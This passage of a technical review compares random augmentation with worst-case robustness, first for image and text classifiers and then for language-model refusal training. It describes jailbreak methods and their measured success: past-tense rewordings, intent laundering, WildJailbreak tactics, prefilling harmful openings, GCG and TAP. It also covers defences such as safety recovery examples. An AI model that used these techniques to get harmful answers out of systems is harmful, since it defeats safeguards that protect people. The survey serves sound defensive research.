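Poor coverage of the most extreme changes explains only a small part of the failures. The grid includes the corners of the range, such as a full 30° rotation with a full shift both ways, and random draws rarely land close to those. Engstrom and colleagues also trained classifiers on a wider range, with rotations up to 40° and shifts up to about 13%, so that every grid point was well inside the training range. Worst-case accuracy rose from 58.9% to 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 33.9% on ImageNet. Worst-of-10 training on the original range helped considerably more on both.

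An attacker can also defeat a classifier with a kind of change it wasn't trained on, even if it was trained against searched changes. Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers adversarially trained against small pixel changes. Under a grid search over rotations and shifts, these classifiers were 6.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, barely better than the standard classifier, and 1.2% accurate on MNIST, far worse than the standard classifier's 26.0%.

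With ten random tries per picture, the attack reduced the augmented CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 79.9%. If every picture had the same 9.1% chance of failing on each try, accuracy would have fallen to 0.909¹⁰, or about 39%. The errors must therefore cluster on certain pictures, while the classifier gets many others right under nearly every alteration. This is why accuracy did not fall to zero even with 775 tries per picture.

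Gradient-based search was bad at finding these failures. Engstrom and colleagues ran an attack that took 200 gradient steps over the angle and the two shifts. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier was still 62.7% accurate under this attack, which did slightly less damage than a single random alteration. The loss has many peaks across the possible angles and shifts, and the attack gets stuck on low ones. A researcher who used only this attack would have concluded that random augmentation gives 85.9% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under the grid search is 58.9%.

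### Getting more from random draws

Random alterations can protect a classifier better if training includes a consistency penalty. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml added one that works much like the consistency loss in AugMix, and they averaged their results over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | SVHN, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| Random augmentation | 58.3% | 82.6% |
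| Random draws with consistency penalty | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| Worst-of-10 with consistency penalty | 77.5% | 92.7% |

Random draws with the penalty did slightly better than plain worst-of-10 training and used a fraction of the computation. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml chose the penalty's strength by its accuracy on the test images under the grid search, which slightly favours the penalised methods, but they report that a wide range of strengths beat the versions without the penalty. When both methods used the penalty, worst-of-10 training still beat random draws by four points on CIFAR-10 and two on SVHN.

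Engstrom and colleagues also used random alterations after training. Their classifier applied several small ones to each incoming picture and gave the most common label. On CIFAR-10, this vote raised the worst-case accuracy of the randomly augmented classifier from 58.9% to 69.7%, and that of the classifier given worst-of-10 training on the wider range from 71.2% to 81.5%. The vote works when most alterations close to a damaging one are harmless, because another small random change then usually restores the right label. It needs a classifier that is already accurate on average. On MNIST, it lowered the standard classifier's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

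### Measures between the mean and the maximum

Average-case and worst-case robustness are the two ends of a scale. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define points between them with a single number q. For a picture x with label y, and alterations δ drawn from a distribution μ, they measure

(average of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^q over δ drawn from μ)^(1/q).

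At q = 1, the measure is the average loss. As q grows, the highest losses count for more, and the measure approaches the maximum loss. If 99% of alterations give a loss of 0.1 and 1% give a loss of 10, the measure is about 0.2 at q = 1, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100.

Random sampling estimates this badly at high q, because it seldom finds the rare alterations that matter most. Rice and colleagues instead use a sampler that starts with random draws and gradually shifts towards alterations with higher loss. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and pixel changes of up to 0.03, random sampling gave an estimate of 1.2 at q = 1,000, while the guided sampler gave 5.0. A gradient attack found an average loss of 18.1.

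Which training method gave the lower loss depended on q. Against these pixel changes, the randomly augmented classifier had a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 1 (0.41 versus 0.73) and q = 10 (0.55 versus 0.73). The adversarially trained classifier had the lower loss at q = 100 (0.74 versus 1.49) and under the gradient attack (1.4 versus 14.2).

Rice and colleagues also tested a mixture of flips, crops, scaling and rotations of up to 10°. Random augmentation cut the average loss on these changes by 58% and the highest loss they found by 64%. This agrees with the large worst-case gains that Engstrom and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, and suggests that random augmentation protects much better when a few numbers are enough to describe each change.

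The compromise that Robey and colleagues propose, which ignores a small share ρ of alterations, counts a picture as correct if

P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ, with δ drawn from the distribution r.

To train for this, they draw random alterations and minimise the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. This average is at least as high as the loss that the model exceeds on only a fraction ρ of alterations, so reducing the average pushes that loss down too.

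Their main theoretical result concerns a simple problem with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions. For any fixed ρ above zero, the extra error from this requirement shrinks towards zero as d grows, at a rate of 1/√d. If the classifier must withstand every alteration, the extra error does not shrink. As in the geometric argument of Ford and colleagues, this is because a random change in many dimensions moves a point very little in any single direction. A classifier can therefore withstand 99% of random changes without much extra error, but that is little evidence that it can withstand an adversary who moves a point straight towards the boundary.

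Robey and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on pixel changes of up to 8/255. For 88.6% of pictures, their method was correct on at least 99% of random changes, compared with 79.2% of pictures for random augmentation and 82.9% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Under a gradient attack within the same limits, their method's accuracy was 0.7%, while the same adversarially trained classifier reached 50.0%. Their method kept almost all of its accuracy on unaltered pictures (93.8%, against 84.8% for adversarial training), so it may suit a system that faces only random noise.

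### From pictures to text

Random and searched changes also differ in their effects on text. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, a language model, on classifying film reviews. For more than 90% of the reviews, the model had a better than 90% chance of withstanding random substitutions of similar words. But a search fooled it on more than 89.7% of reviews by changing 4.5 words on average.

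Exhaustive search is possible for text only when the allowed changes are very limited. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to three typos in a sentence from a film review, each replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. Even this gave up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence. They tried every version and compared the result with that of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to swap.

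| Training | Unaltered sentences | HotFlip | Every allowed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial training with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Training on a worst-case bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training on random typos barely helped, even though the test used only the kinds of typos used in training. Adversarial training appeared to work well against the attack used in training, but the full search found changes that caused errors on most sentences. HotFlip had failed to change the model's prediction for one sentence, but changing "seen" to "sern" turned it from negative to positive.

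The last method in the table calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network could produce for any allowed version of the sentence. These ranges give an upper limit on the worst-case loss without any search, and training lowers that limit.

Exhaustive testing becomes impossible with longer texts. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) let an adversary replace each word of a film review with a similar one, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions. Training in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, by comparison, showed the network each picture only about 100 to 200 times. On the film reviews, an attack using a genetic algorithm reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 8% and a randomly augmented one's to 35%. The calculated bound guaranteed only 0.3% for the augmented classifier,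 so its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35%. A classifier trained on the bound scored 75.0% against the attack, with 74.2% guaranteed, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81% instead of 89%.

Random augmentation did much better in a second test by Jia and colleagues, raising accuracy under attack from about 40% to about 70%, close to the 75% that training on the bound achieved. In this test, the classifier judged whether one short sentence followed from another. The adversary could alter only the second sentence, and short sentences leave it fewer words to change.

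These methods depend on a list of permitted changes, which is hard to write even for single words. Jia and colleagues considered making a classifier treat all similar words as identical, but following chains of similar words put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attacker trying to get past refusal training has far more freedom, since they can use any rewording that still gets a useful answer. Researchers cannot list those rewordings, and Huang and colleagues calculated bounds only for networks with a few layers. A test of refusal training therefore has to rely on the rewordings an attack finds.

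## Reworded requests: adding past-tense examples to refusal training

In 2024, many language models that refused a harmful request would answer it when it was reworded in the past tense, as a question about how people used to do something. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, measured how often this worked and tried to prevent it by adding past-tense examples to a model's training data. This is data augmentation in its simplest form, with added examples that cover one known alteration.

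### Twenty rewordings per request

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from the public benchmark JBB-Behaviors. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request 20 times, and a request counted as broken if at least one rewording obtained a harmful answer. This attacker can only send prompts and doesn't adapt to failed tries, since every rewording comes from the same instruction. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based check each rated the answers. The table gives some of the success rates.

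| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

GPT-4o's attack success rate was 73% under the rule-based check. The size of the effect varied across the three judges, but it was large under all of them for most models, including R2D2, which was adversarially trained against GCG. The attack also worked on OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of its answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker.

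A single past-tense rewording succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. That is the better figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests, because extra tries raise any success rate. If every request had an independent 57% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of a request failing all 20 tries would be 0.43²⁰, or about one in 20 million. But 12 of the 100 requests failed all 20, so GPT-4o must have been much more resistant to some requests than to others. More tries might still have worked for some of the 12, since a request with a 5% chance per try fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time. On a different set of 50 requests, every request succeeded within 100 tries.

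The attack worked best on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the second group contains more telltale words, which can trigger a refusal in any tense.

They also tried a static attack, using GCG strings that other researchers had optimised against Vicuna, an older model. According to the Llama-3 judge, these strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense rewordings succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. A test that used only the old strings would have made GPT-4o look far safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it was more vulnerable to past-tense rewordings.

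### Adding the rewording to the training data

Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a short refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Only the number of ordinary conversations varied, so the training set shrank from about 19,700 examples when refusals made up 2% of it to about 1,300 when they made up 30%.

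| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense ASR, Llama-3 judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The over-refusal column is the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused.

A few hundred examples were enough to stop a known rewording, even on requests that were not in the training data. With only 50 test requests, the difference between 0% and 2% is a single request. Zero successes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 5.8% on similar requests.

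Raising the share of refusals in the training mixture from 2% to 5% cut the ASR from 24% to zero but raised over-refusal from 6% to 22%. Raising the share further nearly tripled over-refusal without measurably improving safety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider the 2% mixture a good compromise, because Llama-3 8B had a similar ASR (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests.

The test used the same kind of rewording as the training data, on requests from the same ten categories, so it measures average-case robustness to one alteration. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the fine-tuned models on future-tense or other rewordings, or against an attacker who adapted to them. The models may have learned to recognise harmful intent in general, but the result is equally consistent with their having learned to refuse past-tense questions on certain topics.

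They suspect that refusal training carries over between languages because a model represents the same request similarly in each, whereas different tenses need different representations. If so, a model would need training examples in both tenses. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives some evidence that this claim is too strong. In that paper, safety training on only plain harmful requests also substantially lowered the success rate of past-tense attacks, though the rate remained high.

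*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models, with refusals making up 5% or 30% of the training data.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, 5% | ASR, 30% | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal, 5% | Over-refusal, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 21% | 3% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 47% | 0% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 0% | 0% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
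| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 21% | 8% | 43.5% | 57.9% | 91.8% |

The over-refusal test here uses harmless requests chosen for their difficulty, so its rates are not comparable with those for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the trade-off is the same, only steeper. A model that refuses 98.5% of these harmless requests has probably not learned much about harm, so its ASR of zero means little. At 5%, the fix was only partial on three of the four models. It was complete on Gemma, but Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.2 to 43.1. Some of the differences may be due to the amount of data, because Gemma and OLMo trained on 5,000 examples and the other two on 1,000. The training and test requests also seem to come from the same 100, so these results are weaker evidence that the fix carries over to new requests.

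Park and colleagues propose a more targeted method that finds the parts of the network most involved in successful past-tense attacks and adjusts their influence during fine-tuning. It lowered the ASR on Llama to 8%, with over-refusal at 66.8%. This is a better balance than the 30% mixture achieved, but over-refusal was still more than twice its original level.

### Training on thousands of jailbreak tactics

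The past tense is one of many possible rewordings. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) generated ordinary-looking questions related to a refused request, without asking for jailbreaks or using feedback from the target model. These questions got around refusals for 82% of requests on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. The method can produce up to 1,000 questions per request, compared with 20 past-tense rewordings, so it had many more chances to succeed.

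A developer could respond by training on as many rewordings as possible. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, did this with jailbreaks that ordinary users had written. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly trained model. GPT-4 then identified the tactics in each prompt, such as adding a disclaimer or hiding the request in humour. This gave 105,438 tactics in 5,688 distinct groups. To make a new jailbreak, a language model rewrites a direct request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful.

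The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains about 262,000 prompts with answers. About half are harmful requests, some direct and some written as jailbreaks, paired with refusals. The rest are harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Some of these are also direct, and others use the same jailbreak tactics as the harmful prompts. This is still augmentation, because no step searches for failures of the model being trained, but it adds far more variety than a change of tense.

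Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. They tested it on new prompts made the same way as WildJailbreak's, on "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreak templates that circulated online, and on direct harmful requests.

| Safety data added | ASR, new WildJailbreak prompts | ASR, DAN templates | ASR, direct requests | Over-refusal, harmless jailbreak-style prompts |
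|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests gave little protection against jailbreaks, while training on jailbreaks did not protect against a fifth of direct requests. Training on the full dataset worked well against both, cutting the attack success rate by 98% on new prompts made the same way as the training prompts and by 79% on the DAN templates. As with image corruptions, augmentation helped with unfamiliar alterations, but less than with familiar ones.

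The harmless examples cut over-refusal on jailbreak-style prompts from 54.4% to 1.6%, while the ASR on new WildJailbreak prompts rose by only 1.5 points. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal therefore depends heavily on what else is in the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added ordinary conversations but no harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, which may be one reason their fix caused so many wrong refusals. But harmless examples do not solve every case. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that training on pairs of plain and jailbroken prompts made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer noticeably fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

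Surprisingly, the harmless examples also made the model safer against the DAN templates. The ASR was 36.7% after training on harmful prompts alone and 14.0% after training on all four parts of the mixture. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful prompts can learn to refuse anything written in WildJailbreak's style, which helps little against other styles. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to base its refusals on the content of the request. The full mixture also contained more examples, which may account for part of the improvement.

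The number of safety examples also mattered. In a separate test with 150,000 general examples, 2,000 safety examples made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests correctly.

### A new search after training

The main results for WildJailbreak come from fixed sets of prompts and include no attack designed against the trained model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a later paper that presents a family of open language models, also uses fixed sets of jailbreaks in its safety evaluation, including WildJailbreak's test prompts.

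*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) shows how much such tests can miss. It describes a search that builds a varied collection of 100 jailbreak prompts against a chosen model, using earlier successes as starting points for new ones. The researchers ran it 15 times against Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. The success rate of the 300 prompts from the other three runs fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the success rate of PAIR, an attack not used in the training, fell from 14% to zero. But when the researchers ran their search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new collection worked.

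Training more than halved the success rate of a new search, but it had seemed to almost solve the problem when tested on the old prompts. These training prompts came from a search against the same model, so the experiment is closer to one round of adversarial training than to augmentation. A fixed recipe such as WildJailbreak's uses no information about the model's particular weaknesses, so there is little reason to expect it to hold up better against a new search.

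### Newer models

Past-tense requests still got past some models' refusals in 2025. In an exercise where OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 60 prohibited questions, with about 20 variations of each. Both Claude models were generally robust but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. OpenAI gives no separate success rate for past-tense requests.

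Some of these failures are debatable. In one of OpenAI's examples, the Claude models answered a question about how people had promoted racism in the past by listing segregation laws, propaganda and biased textbooks. Much of that could appear in a school history book. Changing the tense can make a harmful request legitimate, and training a model to refuse every such question would make it worse at answering questions about history.

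Other rewordings remained effective into 2026. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) rewrote requests to remove alarming words while keeping their purpose and details. Across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the average ASR on one popular benchmark from 3.86% to 87.54%. An answer counted only if a judge found it both unsafe and practical. When the attacker could revise failed attempts, the ASR reached at least 90% on every model attacked this way. These results suggest that many refusals still depend more on a request's wording than on its purpose.

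Rewording requests in the past tense also works against image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) compares a single past-tense rewording with an adaptive version that changes the historical framing after each refusal. In one set of results, adaptation raised the average attack success rate across three generators from 33.8% to 62.3%. The abstract gives higher rates for the adaptive attack, between 67% and 100%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

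The strongest language models are now much harder to break with a single rewording. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. One attack rewrote each request once in a more persuasive form, without feedback from the target, but none used the past tense alone.

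| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The rates for the fixed disguises are shares of attempts, and each request was attempted six times. Even if every success had been on a different request, the disguises would have broken only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. TAP, which adapts to the model's replies, broke about eight times as many requests on Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many on Fable 5. Franco tested the models as an outside user would, so it is unclear whether augmentation, some other training or a separate filter caused the refusals. The Fable 5.1 figures also come from a later round with a different attacking model.

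TAP succeeded less often on Fable 5 mostly because Fable 5 gave no reply in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts the models did answer, TAP succeeded at nearly the same rate on both (9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8), although the single persuasive rewording worked more than four times as often on Opus 4.8 (3.1% against 0.7%).

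## Safety recovery examples: training refusals that begin mid-answer

Prefilling attacks supply the opening of the answer and leave the request unchanged, unlike the rewordings in the previous section. To defend against them, Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples in which the refusal starts partway through a harmful answer. Other researchers have since tested this kind of augmentation with longer openings, other models and other attacks.

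### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues call a model's safety alignment shallow if training changed its predictions mainly for the first few tokens of an answer. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer made up of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. The probability that the model writes h is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and finishes 90% of the answers it starts. It will give the full harmful answer in only 0.09% of tries, so it will look safe in an ordinary test. If an attacker writes the first token, the first factor no longer matters, and the success rate rises to 90%.

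To see whether real models have this weakness, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with their base models, the versions from before safety training. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 requests, then fed these answers to both versions of each model. At every position k they calculated

KL( P_chat(next token | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(next token | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁) ),

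where KL is the measure of difference between predictions that AugMix also uses. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Deep inside a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

This is suggestive, but not specific to safety. Qi and colleagues note that other researchers found the same pattern in ordinary text, where the differences between base and chat models also fade as an answer gets longer. Two other tests are more direct. In the first, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50% when the answer already contained some harmful tokens. In the second, beginning the answer with a refusal phrase reduced the base Llama-2-7B model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%. A model can therefore pass an ordinary safety test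 by learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

Shallow alignment can also help attackers who don't write any of the model's answer themselves. GCG, for example, only needs to make the model start by agreeing, because the model tends to continue from there. An attacker who samples many answers may get one that happens not to start with a refusal.

### The training recipe

The remedy is to keep the probability of the rest of a harmful answer low at every depth, not just at the start. Qi and colleagues call their training data safety recovery examples and make them as follows:

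1. Collect 256 harmful requests that do not appear in the test sets.
2. Have Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal r to each request, and a jailbroken copy of the same model write a harmful answer h.
3. Each time a request comes up in training, draw a length k. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random whole number from 1 to 100.
4. Place the first k tokens of h at the start of the answer, and train the model to write r next.

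The switch to the refusal is abrupt and can come in the middle of a sentence.

The training objective mixes these examples with harmless ones:

α · average of [−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · average of [−log P(y′ | x′)], with α = 0.2.

Here x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it. These pairs discourage the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. Training made ten passes over the 256 requests, so the model saw each one with a harmful opening about five times.

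This is augmentation, because the recipe draws the length of the harmful opening at random and does not search for openings that the current model fails to recover from. If attackers had to use a given harmful answer, they could vary only the length of the opening. Random draws should cover so few options well, as they did for rotated and shifted pictures on MNIST. But real attackers can also choose the words, which gives them far more freedom.

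### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The next table shows attack success rates before and after this training. HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are published sets of harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 56.1% | 3.4% |
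| Prefilling, 40 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Many sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Training on safety recovery examples cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 92% to 94%, depending on the length of the prefill. It cut the success rate of GCG by 50% on one set of requests and 71% on the other, although the training data contained no GCG strings. A likely reason is that the augmented model can refuse even after it has started to agree.

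The training openings came from a jailbroken Llama-2 and the test openings from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the prefilling result does not just reflect memorising one model's style. However, this was an average-case test, because all the test lengths were within the training range and nobody searched for openings that worked especially well. Even trying each of the four lengths once would help an attacker, who would then succeed on at least 4.5% of requests and at most 13.6%, the sum of the four rates.

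The augmentation made the model only slightly less useful for ordinary tasks. Judges preferred answers from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat over those from an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the augmented model.

### How well GCG was aimed at the defence

According to the paper's appendix, Qi and colleagues optimised new GCG strings on each model they tested, including the augmented one. This matters because figures from old strings would mean little. The team ran the search ten times per model because it often failed to converge, and reported the average of the three most successful runs.

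But the attack optimised for an agreeing opening, which the augmented model had been trained to recover from. An attacker who knew about the defence could optimise for a longer stretch of the harmful answer, or for a low chance of refusal after the opening. They could also optimise a separate string for each request, whereas this attack trained one string on 50 requests and used it on all of them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that future adaptive attacks may defeat their methods. The standard attack still worked on almost one request in five, and its success rates of 18.4% and 19.0% are lower bounds on what a worst-case attacker could achieve.

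### Longer openings and disguised requests

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models on harmful openings longer than any in training. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave the first part of each answer to the model under test and checked whether its next 50 tokens contained a refusal phrase.

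After openings of 500 tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while a version trained with recovery examples refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time. The recipe places refusals only within about the first hundred tokens, so the model had learned to refuse later in an answer than its training examples did. Even so, its refusal rate had been about 90% after 100 tokens, so an attacker could avoid many refusals by supplying a longer opening.

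The 50-token window may understate how safe the model is, because a model fails if it refuses slightly later or switches to harmless text without refusing. An attacker also needs a source for the 500 tokens, although a weaker or jailbroken model could write them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran four attacks that change the request. The table shows success rates on 50 requests from AdvBench, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

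| Attack | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, augmented | Gemma-2-9B, original | Gemma-2-9B, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 72% | 34% | 56% | 18% |
| AutoDAN | 58% | 2% | 92% | 94% |
| PAIR | 18% | 6% | 70% | 60% |
| TAP | 40% | 6% | 88% | 78% |

On Llama-2, recovery examples helped against every attack. On Gemma-2, they cut GCG's success rate by about two thirds but hardly affected the attacks that rewrite the request in natural language. A second set of 100 requests gave a similar result for Gemma-2. AutoDAN succeeded on 76% of them both before and after the training, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the failure.

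One possible explanation is that the recipe uses only plain harmful requests, so the model may not recognise that its answer has gone wrong when the request is disguised. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose internal values immediately after the prompt did not clearly separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. But this does not explain why Llama-2 benefited so much more than Gemma-2. The paper also does not specify whether the attacks were optimised separately on the augmented models, so it is unclear how well they targeted those models.

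The researchers who ran these tests were proposing a rival defence. Chat models begin each answer after a fixed marker, and the rival defence inserts this marker again mid-answer. One version stops the answer if the model then starts to refuse. The other uses a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values at the marker and decides whether to stop. After 500-token openings, the classifier stopped at least 99.7% of harmful answers on Gemma-2, far more than recovery examples did.

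That comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because its harmful training examples and the openings in the test both came from a jailbroken GPT model. The classifier also works only while the developer controls the system, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch it off. Training on recovery examples changes the model's parameters, so it still offers some protection when an attacker runs the model and writes the start of its answers.

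### Why estimates of GCG's success differ

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report a much better result for the same kind of augmentation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025). On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on only 1.6% of requests. They too were proposing a different defence, against which GCG succeeded on 0.4%, so they had no obvious reason to make recovery examples look good.

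| Study | Judge | GCG on original model | GCG on augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Humans | 51.0% | 1.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 72% | 34% |

The choice of judge probably explains part of the spread. All three used requests from AdvBench, but the sets also differed, with Bach and colleagues using 384 requests and Zhang and colleagues using 50.

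How the studies combine repeated searches may matter more. Bach and colleagues averaged all five of their GCG runs, while Qi and colleagues averaged the best three of ten. Suppose exactly three of those ten runs on the augmented model had converged, each with a success rate of 19%, and the other seven had scored zero. The average over all ten would then have been 5.7%, and a random five of the ten would have had a 50% chance of including at most one that converged.

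The reported spread fits this explanation. One run at 8% and four at zero would give the reported mean of 1.6% and standard deviation of 3.6 points. On the original model, the mean was 51.0% and the standard deviation was 42.9 points, so some searches must have failed almost completely even without a defence. A low average can therefore result from failed searches as well as from a robust model. An attacker can repeat the search and keep the best string, so the best runs are a better guide to worst-case robustness than the average.

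Llama-2 may also be unusually easy to protect. Bach and colleagues tested prefilling with openings that come with AdvBench, which avoid an immediate refusal but contain little harmful content. These succeeded on 23.0% of requests to the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.8% after training with recovery examples. The same kind of opening succeeded on 85.9% to 96.1% of requests to three newer models. The rival defence lowered the rate to 0.5% on Llama-2 but only to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. The effect of recovery examples could be similarly uneven across models.

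### Weak training signals or missing examples

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to missing training examples. Bach and colleagues instead blame the way that language models learn. The loss for a training answer y is a sum over its tokens,

−[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)],

and each term contributes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the correction to the model's parameters. They argue that early tokens get stronger corrections for two reasons. Early tokens depend on less preceding text, so the signal passes through a shorter chain of dependencies. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive corrections from many terms. On this account, safety training runs out of force before it reaches the later parts of an answer.

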